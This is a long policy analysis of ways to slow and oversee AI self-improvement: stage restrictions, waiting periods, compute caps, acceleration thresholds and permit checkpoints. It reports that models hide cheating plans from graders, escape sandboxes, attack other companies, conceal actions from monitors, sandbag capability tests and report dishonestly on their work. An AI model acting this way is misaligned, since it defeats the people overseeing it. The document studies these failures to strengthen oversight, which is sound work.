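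Evaluators, however, have the highest share of recent papers, so researchers are now quickly automating the stage where human judgement seems most valuable. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop most consequential when the system rewrites its own definition of "better".

Paper counts are only a rough guide to practice. The researchers chose the search terms, and one person checked the classification. Frontier companies also publish little about their most advanced work, so automation inside those companies could easily be further along than the papers show.

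### What companies restrict now

OpenAI restricts how AI may grade AI. Under guidelines it published in late September, automated graders should not be able to see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a grader could see it and marked down any plan to cheat, the model might learn to stop writing such plans while continuing to cheat. People would then lose one of their best sources of evidence about the model's aims.

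The rule that AI graders may not see a model's reasoning during training is well designed because it is narrow. AI can still grade millions of answers, so developers lose very little, and a company can enforce the rule by removing the reasoning before the grader receives the text. But the rule is easy to break by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A legal version of the rule should therefore require a technical barrier, not just an instruction to staff.

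The same guidelines call for manual as well as automated review of training data. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

Some restrictions stop a stage of training for everyone. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened the environments in which its models train, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that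 summer.

These pauses dealt with what models might do during training, such as escaping their environments and attacking other companies. They did not reserve any decisions for people once training resumed. A company could fully secure its environments and still let agents write all the scoring rules, so a pause is a poor substitute for a lasting restriction on who makes decisions.

OpenAI's rules also apply at earlier stages as models become more dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model could advance. It also said that frontier training should take place without live internet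 access. That restricts what a model can access during training but doesn't limit its role in designing the next model.

Outsiders may soon see more of the reward stage. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an agreement for six people from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, to spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine training data and records to see, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

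### Whether the autonomy moves elsewhere

The stages of training depend on each other, so a company that loses autonomy at one stage may use more of it at the next. If a law required people to design all reward signals, a company could still have its agents write ten answers to each question, keep the best one and train the successor on the answers they kept. The agents would formally have only prepared data, but by choosing which answers to keep, they would have decided what behaviour to strengthen. Training on selected answers is a standard technique. STaR, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues describe, has a model produce worked solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

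The law could avoid this by restricting a function instead of a named stage. If people had to choose the rules that determine which behaviour training strengthens, the requirement would cover scores, filters and hand-picked examples. It would also cover an AI system that grades answers by interpreting a human-written document, so people would need to approve the instructions that system follows.

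Restrictions on training stages are harder to apply to improvement outside those stages, such as when agents rewrite their own instructions or a method updates the model's weights while people are using it. For now, this way around a restriction may be limited. In one benchmark, instructions written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by AI gave no measurable gain. Several research groups are working to close that gap, so a rule that relied on it could quickly become outdated.

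There is already some evidence that restricting one stage of training shifts work to another. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the compute went to training other models. In September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI still hopes to put the same base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, through further reinforcement learning. That could be sensible if the fault arose during reinforcement learning, but the fault might well return if it came from the pretraining data.

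Displacement doesn't make a restriction useless by itself. Suppose a restriction removes *R* units of expected harm from one stage, a share *d* of the autonomy moves to another stage, and it is *h* times as harmful there. The net reduction in harm is:

*R* × (1 − *d* × *h*)

Suppose a restriction at one stage of training moves 85% of the autonomy there to another stage and eliminates the rest. If autonomy is equally harmful at both stages, the restriction prevents 15% of the original harm. If it is half as harmful at the second stage, the restriction prevents about 58%. But if it is 1.5 times as harmful there because errors are harder to find, the restriction increases total harm. A ban on AI-led architecture research that pushed agents into generating training data could have this effect.

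Some decisions are also much harder to avoid than others. A company can swap one way of shaping a model's behaviour for another, but it can't get a new frontier model without a large training run, and the new model can't work on its successor until someone lets it. Keeping people in charge of these decisions and the safety verdict should therefore cause less displacement than restricting data or architecture. The first of the four safeguards is also fairly resistant to displacement, because it requires developers to understand the process wherever the autonomy ends up.

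Safety evaluation is still vulnerable, because people could continue to make the final judgment while AI took over all the work that informs it. Some researchers want to train AI evaluators to improve so that they keep up with the models they judge. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this solves the problem of a system evaluating its own work or just moves it elsewhere.

A-Evolve-Training offers some hope here. Partway through, the system detected that some changes were pushing its internal score to record highs without improving its external results, and it began penalizing candidates for such changes. It could detect this only because it had an external measure for comparison. A stage restriction could similarly require at least one set of safety tests that people design and that the agents can neither see nor change.

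## Waiting periods between generations and limits on the rate of improvement

A company could keep people in charge of every important training decision and still produce a new model generation every month. Waiting periods and rate limits are meant to slow that pace so that people have time to understand one generation before it helps build the next.

The best-known proposal is in the essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. It outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". This last element would block models that reach certain capability levels until safety and security have improved to match. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use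 a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has taken two smaller steps by itself. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving the capabilities of later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that the delay could grow over time. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the postponement if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by then. He acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the delay.

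Because the 14-day wait recurs with every generation and the postponement happens only once, a fairly short wait could matter more over several generations than a longer postponement.

### How much a wait slows development

Suppose a company takes *C* days to get from one generation to the next, and a law adds a wait of *W* days. If all work on the successor stops during the wait, each cycle takes *C* + *W* days, and the pace of new generations falls by:

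*W* ÷ (*C* + *W*)

A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen a 180-day cycle to between 240 and 270 days and slow the pace by 25% to 33%. If the company had a 45-day cycle, a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 135 days and slow the pace by 67%.

| Length of cycle | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% slower | 25% slower | 33% slower |
| 90 days | 13% slower | 40% slower | 50% slower |
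| 45 days | 24% slower | 57% slower | 67% slower |

A fixed wait restricts a company more as its development cycle gets shorter, even if nobody measures the acceleration. If work on each generation cannot start until the previous one's wait ends, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the company's agents work, and a 14-day wait allows about 26. The wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, so that improvement could still grow.

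These percentages assume that nothing happens during the wait, which is unrealistic. The company's staff would keep working, and so would its previous model, which has already served its own wait. If research goes *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then *W* days of work with the old model replace *W* ÷ *k* days of work with the new one. As long as the wait ends before the successor is finished, the delay is only:

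*D* = *W* × (1 − 1 ÷ *k*)

If the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays the successor by 18 days. A 180-day cycle then takes 198 days, so the pace falls by about 9% instead of 33%. If the new model makes research twice as fast, the delay is 45 days and the pace falls by 20%. A wait therefore slows a company only a little when each model is slightly better at research than its predecessor, and a lot when the improvement is large, which is probably when outsiders would most want a delay.

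The formula stops working when the wait is longer than the cycle. With a 45-day cycle, an old model that was only a little slower would finish the successor in about 56 days, well before a 90-day wait ended. The company would soon be developing each generation with models two or more generations old. The size of the slowdown would depend on how quickly models were getting better at research.

A company can also arrange its schedule around the wait. A large pretraining run takes weeks, and the new model might have little work to do during that time. Safety testing before internal use also takes time anyway. If Anthropic already spent two weeks testing each model before its researchers could use it, a 14-day wait that started at the end of training would add no delay.

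### Whether the proposed waits are long enough

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of Anthropic's steps and of the proposed law. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model, which he admits is generous.

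| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide distributions. The delays in the second column are probably larger because more waits occur before the later milestone, and because the new models being held back are more useful for research by then. The six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. Most of the progress in his model comes from continued research, which the postponement doesn't stop.

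Häggström makes a much simpler calculation. He assumes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. The waits then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions optimistic and finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. Judging by Lifland's figures, the real delay would be even shorter, although the two calculations don't end at the same event. With Häggström's method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, several times as much as Lifland expects.

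The value of a few months' delay depends on how long people need to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He still supports a 90-day wait, though he would prefer a longer one, and sees some value in companies practising it now. The wait could be enormously helpful if safety research were a few months behind capabilities, but if it were a decade behind, the wait would be of little use except as preparation for something stricter.

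Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that unconditionally. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's leaders similarly want common industry standards, so that companies that take longer to secure their systems don't lose out to faster ones. A law would largely solve this problem among American companies. In Common Dreams, Representative Casar responds to Amodei's plan by repeating his call to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, which a waiting period would not do.

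Outsiders can't easily verify either of Anthropic's steps. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to start. In the October prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that the company did delay something. Embedded evaluators could check the dates and how each new model is used, but only if they had the records.

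Another objection is that waiting could be risky. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worries that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed deploying it, someone would steal the model or the techniques behind it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him saying that security at the leading companies isn't strong enough. A thief wouldn't observe the waiting period, so the careful company could fall behind a careless one. But the company would have to keep the model secure with or without a wait, and it could still use the model to find holes in its defences. The objection is a good reason to require strong security before training starts, which is what Anthropic says its postponement is for.

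Jeremy Howard, the fast.ai co-founder who opposes licensing AI developers, has suggested a restriction under which the leading laboratory would not use its own best model for frontier research, but its competitors could still use theirs.

Howard's suggestion would narrow the gap between the leader and everyone else, whereas a wait that applied to all companies would leave it much as it was. It also doesn't require a fixed number of days. But if the leader's best model made research 1.25 times as fast as its second-best, the restriction would slow the leader by at most 20%, and it wouldn't slow the company in second place at all. The leader might also buy access to a competitor's model that was nearly as good. Somebody would have to decide which company was leading, and a company could avoid the restriction by withholding its best test results.

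### What counts as a new generation

The proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's 14-day wait would apply to models that advance the frontier. Neither phrase is precise, so a company could avoid the wait by calling its next generation an update.

Version numbers would not help a regulator identify a new generation, because the company chooses them. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A release labelled 5.2 could be a minor repair or a model that does much better research than its predecessor.

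Suppose a law defined a new generation as a model that scored at least five points higher than its predecessor on some capability index. A company could release three updates that each added four points, gaining 12 points without ever having to wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each update with the best model that had already completed a waiting period. The first update would still be exempt, but the second would be eight points higher and would have to wait.

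elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, avoid the question of what a generation is. Writing under their user names on the forum LessWrong, they define a lag of *X* months as a rule that a company may do AI research only with models at least *X* months old. Alternatively, it may use newer models as long as they are no more capable than the ones it had trained *X* months earlier. An update that only fixed a fault could go into use at once, and an update that made the model more capable would wait whatever the company called it.

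They also describe a freeze, which sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research. Unlike a lag, which only delays improvement in the models that do the research, a freeze stops it at the chosen level. People could still make progress with help from the permitted models, so a freeze isn't a pause. But it would need a good test of research ability, and the company would have a strong incentive to have its models score badly.

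If the waiting period began only when training finished, researchers could use an earlier copy of the model during the wait. Companies save copies throughout training, and one from two weeks before the end might be almost as capable as the finished model. The law should therefore cover unfinished versions of a model and start the waiting period from the last change that made the model more capable.

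A company could also transfer the new model's abilities to an old one by having the new model answer a large number of research questions and then training the old model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The old model would become a better researcher even though the new one had never been used on a research project. Any rule about waiting periods therefore needs to treat a model trained on another model's output as a new model.

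elifland and romeo distinguish lags that apply only inside the company from lags that also apply to outside users. An internal lag leaves another gap, because Anthropic, for example, could sell a new model to another AI developer, which could use it for research the same day. A uniform lag would prevent this, but the seller would have to recognise AI research among millions of ordinary programming requests. It would be simpler to forbid every frontier developer from using any company's newest models for AI research, because there are few such developers and a regulator could inspect them all.

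### Limits on compute

A government could also set a rate limit, and the easiest quantity to measure for that purpose is compute.

The simplest limit would apply to the growth of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a theoretical model to estimate how slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, this length depends on training compute and the quality of algorithms, and improving algorithms also requires compute for experiments. Because compute and task length have both grown at steady rates, halving the growth rate of compute in the model also halves the growth rate of task length.

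In an invented example, compute grows fourfold each year and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months. If a law allowed compute only to double each year, task length would double every eight months. This large effect depends on the model's assumption that AI systems cannot improve algorithms at an accelerating rate without more compute, which the paper itself calls contestable. If they could, a limit on compute would slow progress less than the model predicts, and it would fail in the situation where governments most want a limit.

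The law also has to specify which compute it counts. A limit on the largest training run would leave a company free to run a thousand times as many small experiments, where most automated research happens. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore proposes a hard cap on all compute used for research and development, with a limit on individual training runs only as a backstop. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax on compute at a rate that rose with their use. The cap is for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as a model with the wrong aims, and the tax is for more gradual harms that society needs time to adapt to.

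*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this purpose and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, the share for making models more capable would fall to about 20%, and the share for serving customers would rise to 51%. More compute would also go to safety research and monitoring for misuse. The company would keep its chips and could earn more from them, which makes the plan easier to accept than one that leaves the chips idle.

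This cap has the same weakness as a percentage cap on autonomous work. If the company tripled its total compute, 20% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as it used for capabilities before. The percentage would have to fall as the company grew, or the law would need an absolute limit as well.

Companies would log every computing job, including which chips it used, who started it and, for research jobs, whether that was an agent. They would convert the use of different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Any work that makes models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also made them safer. This treats safety research much more strictly than Anthropic's 14-day wait, which has an exemption for it. Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to define which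 work should count and that companies might misclassify jobs or use compute elsewhere, but they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

The same logs could help enforce a waiting period, because they would record which model each agent ran on and which research jobs it started. An auditor could check the logs from the two weeks after a new model's training for any capabilities research jobs the model started.

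In a summary of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is several times the delay that Lifland expects from a wait of 60 to 90 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project, but they describe somewhat different milestones, so the comparison is rough. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the time to set up a more durable system of control.

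elifland and romeo find the choice closer than these numbers suggest. They rate compute caps as about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research at once, and the lag would provide more benefit over the long term. This seems sensible, because the two limits have different weaknesses. A cap on compute does little about a model that discovers a much more efficient training method, whereas a lag keeps the newest model out of that search for a while.

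Slower growth could also produce a jump later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress afterwards only if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been and either governments suddenly lift the limit or companies evade it. If available compute quadrupled each year while a law let training compute only double, after three years companies would have 64 times the original amount but could use only 8 times that amount for training. Repealing the law would let them use eight times as much compute in the next training run.

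To avoid this, a legislature could raise the limit gradually instead of removing it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise at a rate officials can adjust, because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. It advises against an absolute pause for the same reason. However, an adjustable rate gives officials a lot of discretion, and companies would lobby for an increase every time the rate came up for review.

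Limits on compute or automated research would also shrink the United States' lead over China, but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies about six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute. A cap that moves compute from research to customers would preserve this advantage, since companies could move it back in an emergency. This argument is weaker if China gets enough chips despite American export controls.

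### Limits on measured capability

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. Compute is only an input to that development, so a government could try to limit the timing directly.

Suppose a law let a company's best model improve by ten points a year on a capability index. The company can't know exactly how a model will score before training it, so it might exceed the allowance by accident. It would then have to keep the model out of AI research until enough time had passed to cover the gain. If the model scores *G* points more than its predecessor, the law allows *r* points a year, and *t* years have passed since the predecessor, the remaining wait in years is:

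*W* = (*G* ÷ *r*) − *t*

A model that scored eight points higher than its predecessor would have to come at least 9.6 months after it, so one that was ready after four months would have to wait another 5.6. Calling the model an update would not shorten the wait, because an update worth one point would need 1.2 months, and eight of them would need the same 9.6 months in total. The wait would grow with the size of the improvement, unlike Anthropic's 14 days or a standard 60 to 90 days.

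The drawback is that the length of the wait depends entirely on the score. An error of two points would change the wait by 2.4 months, and a lower score would benefit the company by shortening it. The company could leave out training that improved the test results, or the model might do badly on purpose if it recognised a test. A general index could also miss a model that had become much better at AI research and slightly worse at everything else. An index of research skills would be more relevant, but the more closely it resembled real research, the fewer outsiders could run it.

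OpenAI's leaders also want to limit capability, but with conditions instead of a fixed rate. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities and requiring safeguards before each successive threshold, Business Standard reports. This plan slows a company only while the safeguards are missing. If the company declared its safeguards ready in advance, it could pass several thresholds in a month. Lifland doubts that anyone can currently judge whether safety has improved enough to justify more capability, and so prefers a cap on compute. Adding a minimum time between thresholds would make the plan less dependent on that judgement.

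### Acceleration thresholds and whether they come too late

A government could also limit how fast AI improves. OpenAI and Anthropic already have thresholds for the rate of progress in their safety policies, but crossing one triggers stricter safeguards rather than a speed limit.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up this pace for several months. The framework's example is going from the o1 model to o3 in four weeks. A model can also reach this level by being a superhuman research scientist.

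Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined this as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. It measured progress by effective compute, which combines the compute used in training with improvements in algorithms. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

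One objection to a threshold based on past progress is that it comes too late, because a company has to make the progress before anyone can measure it. Even OpenAI's framework calls the fivefold acceleration a lagging indicator. At the threshold speed of four weeks per generation, a company that took three months to confirm that the pace was holding would build about three generations in the meantime, which would have taken 15 months at the 2024 rate. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic, and a review of that length would leave time for almost three more. The total is about six generations, which is how many Häggström assumes it would take for a company to lose control.

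Christiano's doubts about risk assessment strengthen this objection. He thinks today's methods are probably not mature enough for detecting when development starts to go wrong, or for responding properly. The objection is weaker against Anthropic's threshold, since progress at twice the normal speed leaves more time to react. If a doubling had to last six months before it counted, the company would by then be six months further ahead than at the old pace. At OpenAI's speed, it would be a year further ahead after only three months.

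These thresholds could arguably still be triggered in time. Forethought suggests that some of the most extreme risks, such as systems that far surpass human experts at hacking or persuasion, may arise only after AI has significantly accelerated AI progress. If so, moderate acceleration is an early sign of those dangers, even though it lags the research that caused it. This supports a low threshold, perhaps 1.5 times the normal pace, but gives little reason to expect that a fivefold one would be triggered in time.

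It is harder to tell whether a low threshold has been crossed, because ordinary variation can look like acceleration. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a little below a doubling, but the range of plausible values extended well above and below that. A law triggered when the central estimate reached two would not have applied. A law triggered when the upper end of the range exceeded two would have applied already, and if the lower end had to exceed two, Anthropic could have accelerated a good deal more before the law applied. Drafters have to choose among these triggers in advance. Since a false alarm would cause some delay, while missing a real acceleration might be irreversible, there is a good case for using the central estimate or even the upper end.

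OpenAI's other trigger, the superhuman research scientist, could in principle apply as soon as a test revealed such a model, without requiring months of past progress. But it depends on a good test of research ability, and a company could disagree with its evaluators about what "superhuman" means. Using both triggers seems better than using either alone, because measured acceleration can catch a model that the tests underrated.

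A company can also weaken a threshold it set for itself. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The threshold could therefore constrain development least when several companies are accelerating at once.

Measured acceleration is more useful for adjusting a limit that already applies than for deciding when to introduce one. A law could start with a 60-day wait and multiply it by the latest estimate of acceleration, so that a company progressing at twice the normal pace would wait 120 days. If the estimate were 1.5 when the true figure was 2, the wait would be 30 days too short, but the company would still have to keep the new model out of AI research for 90 days.

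## Checkpoints, default-off permissions and expiry dates

Unlike a waiting period, which ends after a set time even if nobody has learned anything about the new model, a checkpoint ends only when a named person or body makes and records a decision. If the law also forbids the work until someone approves it, the permission is default-off.

### The steps of a permission

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants agents running on it to help develop the next one. The law first has to define what needs permission. Requiring permission for "using the model for self-improvement" would reopen all the arguments about wording. A rule is easier to apply if it covers an event that leaves a record, such as the first time an agent running on the new model gains the power to change the next model's code, data or rewards.

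The law then lists the evidence the company must supply and the results that would lead to a refusal. This list has to be written before the tests take place, because a company that chooses its tests after seeing the scores will choose the ones it passed.

Next, the work stops until someone makes a decision and records it. The company's computing cluster can enforce this by rejecting any job without a valid permit. The record should state who decided, what they had read and why they agreed. In *What Happens to the No?*, Arvidsson (2026) complains that most organisations in practice accept risks in hallway conversations and comment threads, so when something breaks, people have to reconstruct from memory who knew what.

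Arvidsson prefers aviation's minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be broken when a plane takes off. Each exception has conditions, an owner and an expiry date. Depending on the item, an airline commonly has 3, 10 or 120 days to repair it. A permit for automated research could similarly last 90 days and allow one version of one model to do certain kinds of work, up to a compute limit. A company that retrained the model would need a new permit.

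The last step is a review before the permit expires. It might start on day 60, when the company would report any incidents and compare what the agents did with what it had predicted in its application. If nobody had renewed the permit by day 90, the work would stop. Airlines know from long experience how safely a plane flies without a particular instrument, but nobody has comparable experience with autonomous AI research. The first few permits should therefore probably be shorter and narrower than later ones.

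### When the reviewer is late

Reviewers are often late, and the default determines what happens in the meantime. American drug law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still holding it up when doctors abroad connected the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval.

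A busier or more timid reviewer could have let thalidomide onto the market by doing nothing. The checkpoint also applied only to sales, and Merrell had already sent tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. Some women who took them had babies with birth defects. A checkpoint on the public release of AI models would leave a similar gap, because companies use new models internally first.

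The drawback of a default-off rule is that it delays safe work too. From 2015 to 2019, the Export-Import Bank, a US agency that helps finance exports, couldn't approve deals above $10 million because the Senate had not confirmed enough directors for a quorum. Nobody had decided that any of those deals were bad. Researchers under the 2025 gain-of-function pause had a similar problem when officials missed the deadline for a new policy.

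A simple calculation helps compare the two defaults. Let *p* be the chance that a project is dangerous, *h* the harm that a dangerous project does per day, and *c* the cost of delaying a safe project by a day. If the reviewer is *L* days late, the expected losses are:

- Work continues unless stopped: *p* × *h* × *L*
- Work stops unless approved: (1 − *p*) × *c* × *L*

Both losses are proportional to *L*, so the length of the delay doesn't affect which default is better. Default-off is better whenever *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. If one project in 100 is dangerous and a day's delay costs $1 million, default-off is better only if a dangerous project would do more than $99 million of harm a day.

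This assumes that harm builds up steadily and ends when the reviewer intervenes. If an AI system copied itself out of the company on the first day, a refusal on the tenth would be useless. Irreversible harm therefore makes the case for default-off permissions stronger than the formula suggests.

The default also affects how companies write their applications. A company can benefit from submitting a long and confusing application if the reviewer's silence counts as approval. If silence counts as refusal, the company has good reason to be clear because it wants a quick answer. But an official who fears blame can then block a project indefinitely by never answering. The law could require officials to give written reasons for any delay beyond a deadline, as long as a missed deadline didn't count as approval.

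OpenAI's rules for alarms during training combine the two defaults. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect suspicious activity. If the activity seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause it unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity can therefore continue for about an hour before the default switches to stopping it.

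In September, OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This helps when staff are asleep or away, but a tired engineer could keep the run going by clicking "acknowledge". It would be safer to pause the run unless someone recorded why the alert was false.

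### How the pauses of 2026 ended

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. Right after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one, so these jobs were in effect off by default. On 18 August, a significant number were still waiting, and safety and alignment work had priority.

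By then, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold pending more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The company didn't specify in its August statement what result would be enough, so outsiders had no standard for judging whether a restart would be justified.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI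 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The company reported that it found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence but a fairly low standard, because an agent might also find a difficult route. The tests were at least a serious attempt to find out whether the repairs were necessary, and they revealed faults that a review of paperwork would probably have missed.

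OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. A checkpoint could require such verification before a restart, when finding an unpatched flaw could still prevent harm.

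A company that sets its own conditions for stopping can also remove them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early policies under which developers would halt development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic had made such a pledge but dropped it in February 2026. Under its new policy, inadequate safeguards alone no longer require a pause, because the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has still paused some work since then and postponed its next pretraining run.

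### Safety cases as the evidence

A company could present its evidence for a permission as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, the company might claim that its agents can't send data outside during training, and support this with the design of the network, the results of attempted escapes and the measured reliability of its monitors. If a new test showed that the monitors missed half of all escapes, a reviewer could see which part of the argument had failed.

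OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning call for structured safety documentation. OpenAI describes full safety cases as still an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. A company could therefore follow the guidelines with documentation that falls well short of a safety case.

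IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express adds that developers would keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, which would help a later reviewer check the company's account.

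Several vetoes are better than one if the reviewers think independently. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal problem, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. But if all three read the same summary and the problem isn't in it, the second and third vetoes add nothing. The company could improve the odds by giving each reviewer different raw evidence and having them write down their decisions before they talk.

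In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. A group of internal safety advisers "may" review its decisions about whether a model can advance, under a board committee's oversight. This wording doesn't make clear which decisions the advisers must see. thezvi thought the September guidelines might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

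In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a system in which outside auditors can stop a company if its safety case for deploying a model is unconvincing. He raises two main objections. Thieves could steal a company's research even if it never deployed a dangerous model, and waiting for a dangerous deployment could mean slowing down too late. These objections are weaker against OpenAI's guidelines, which apply during training, but even those don't cover earlier research.

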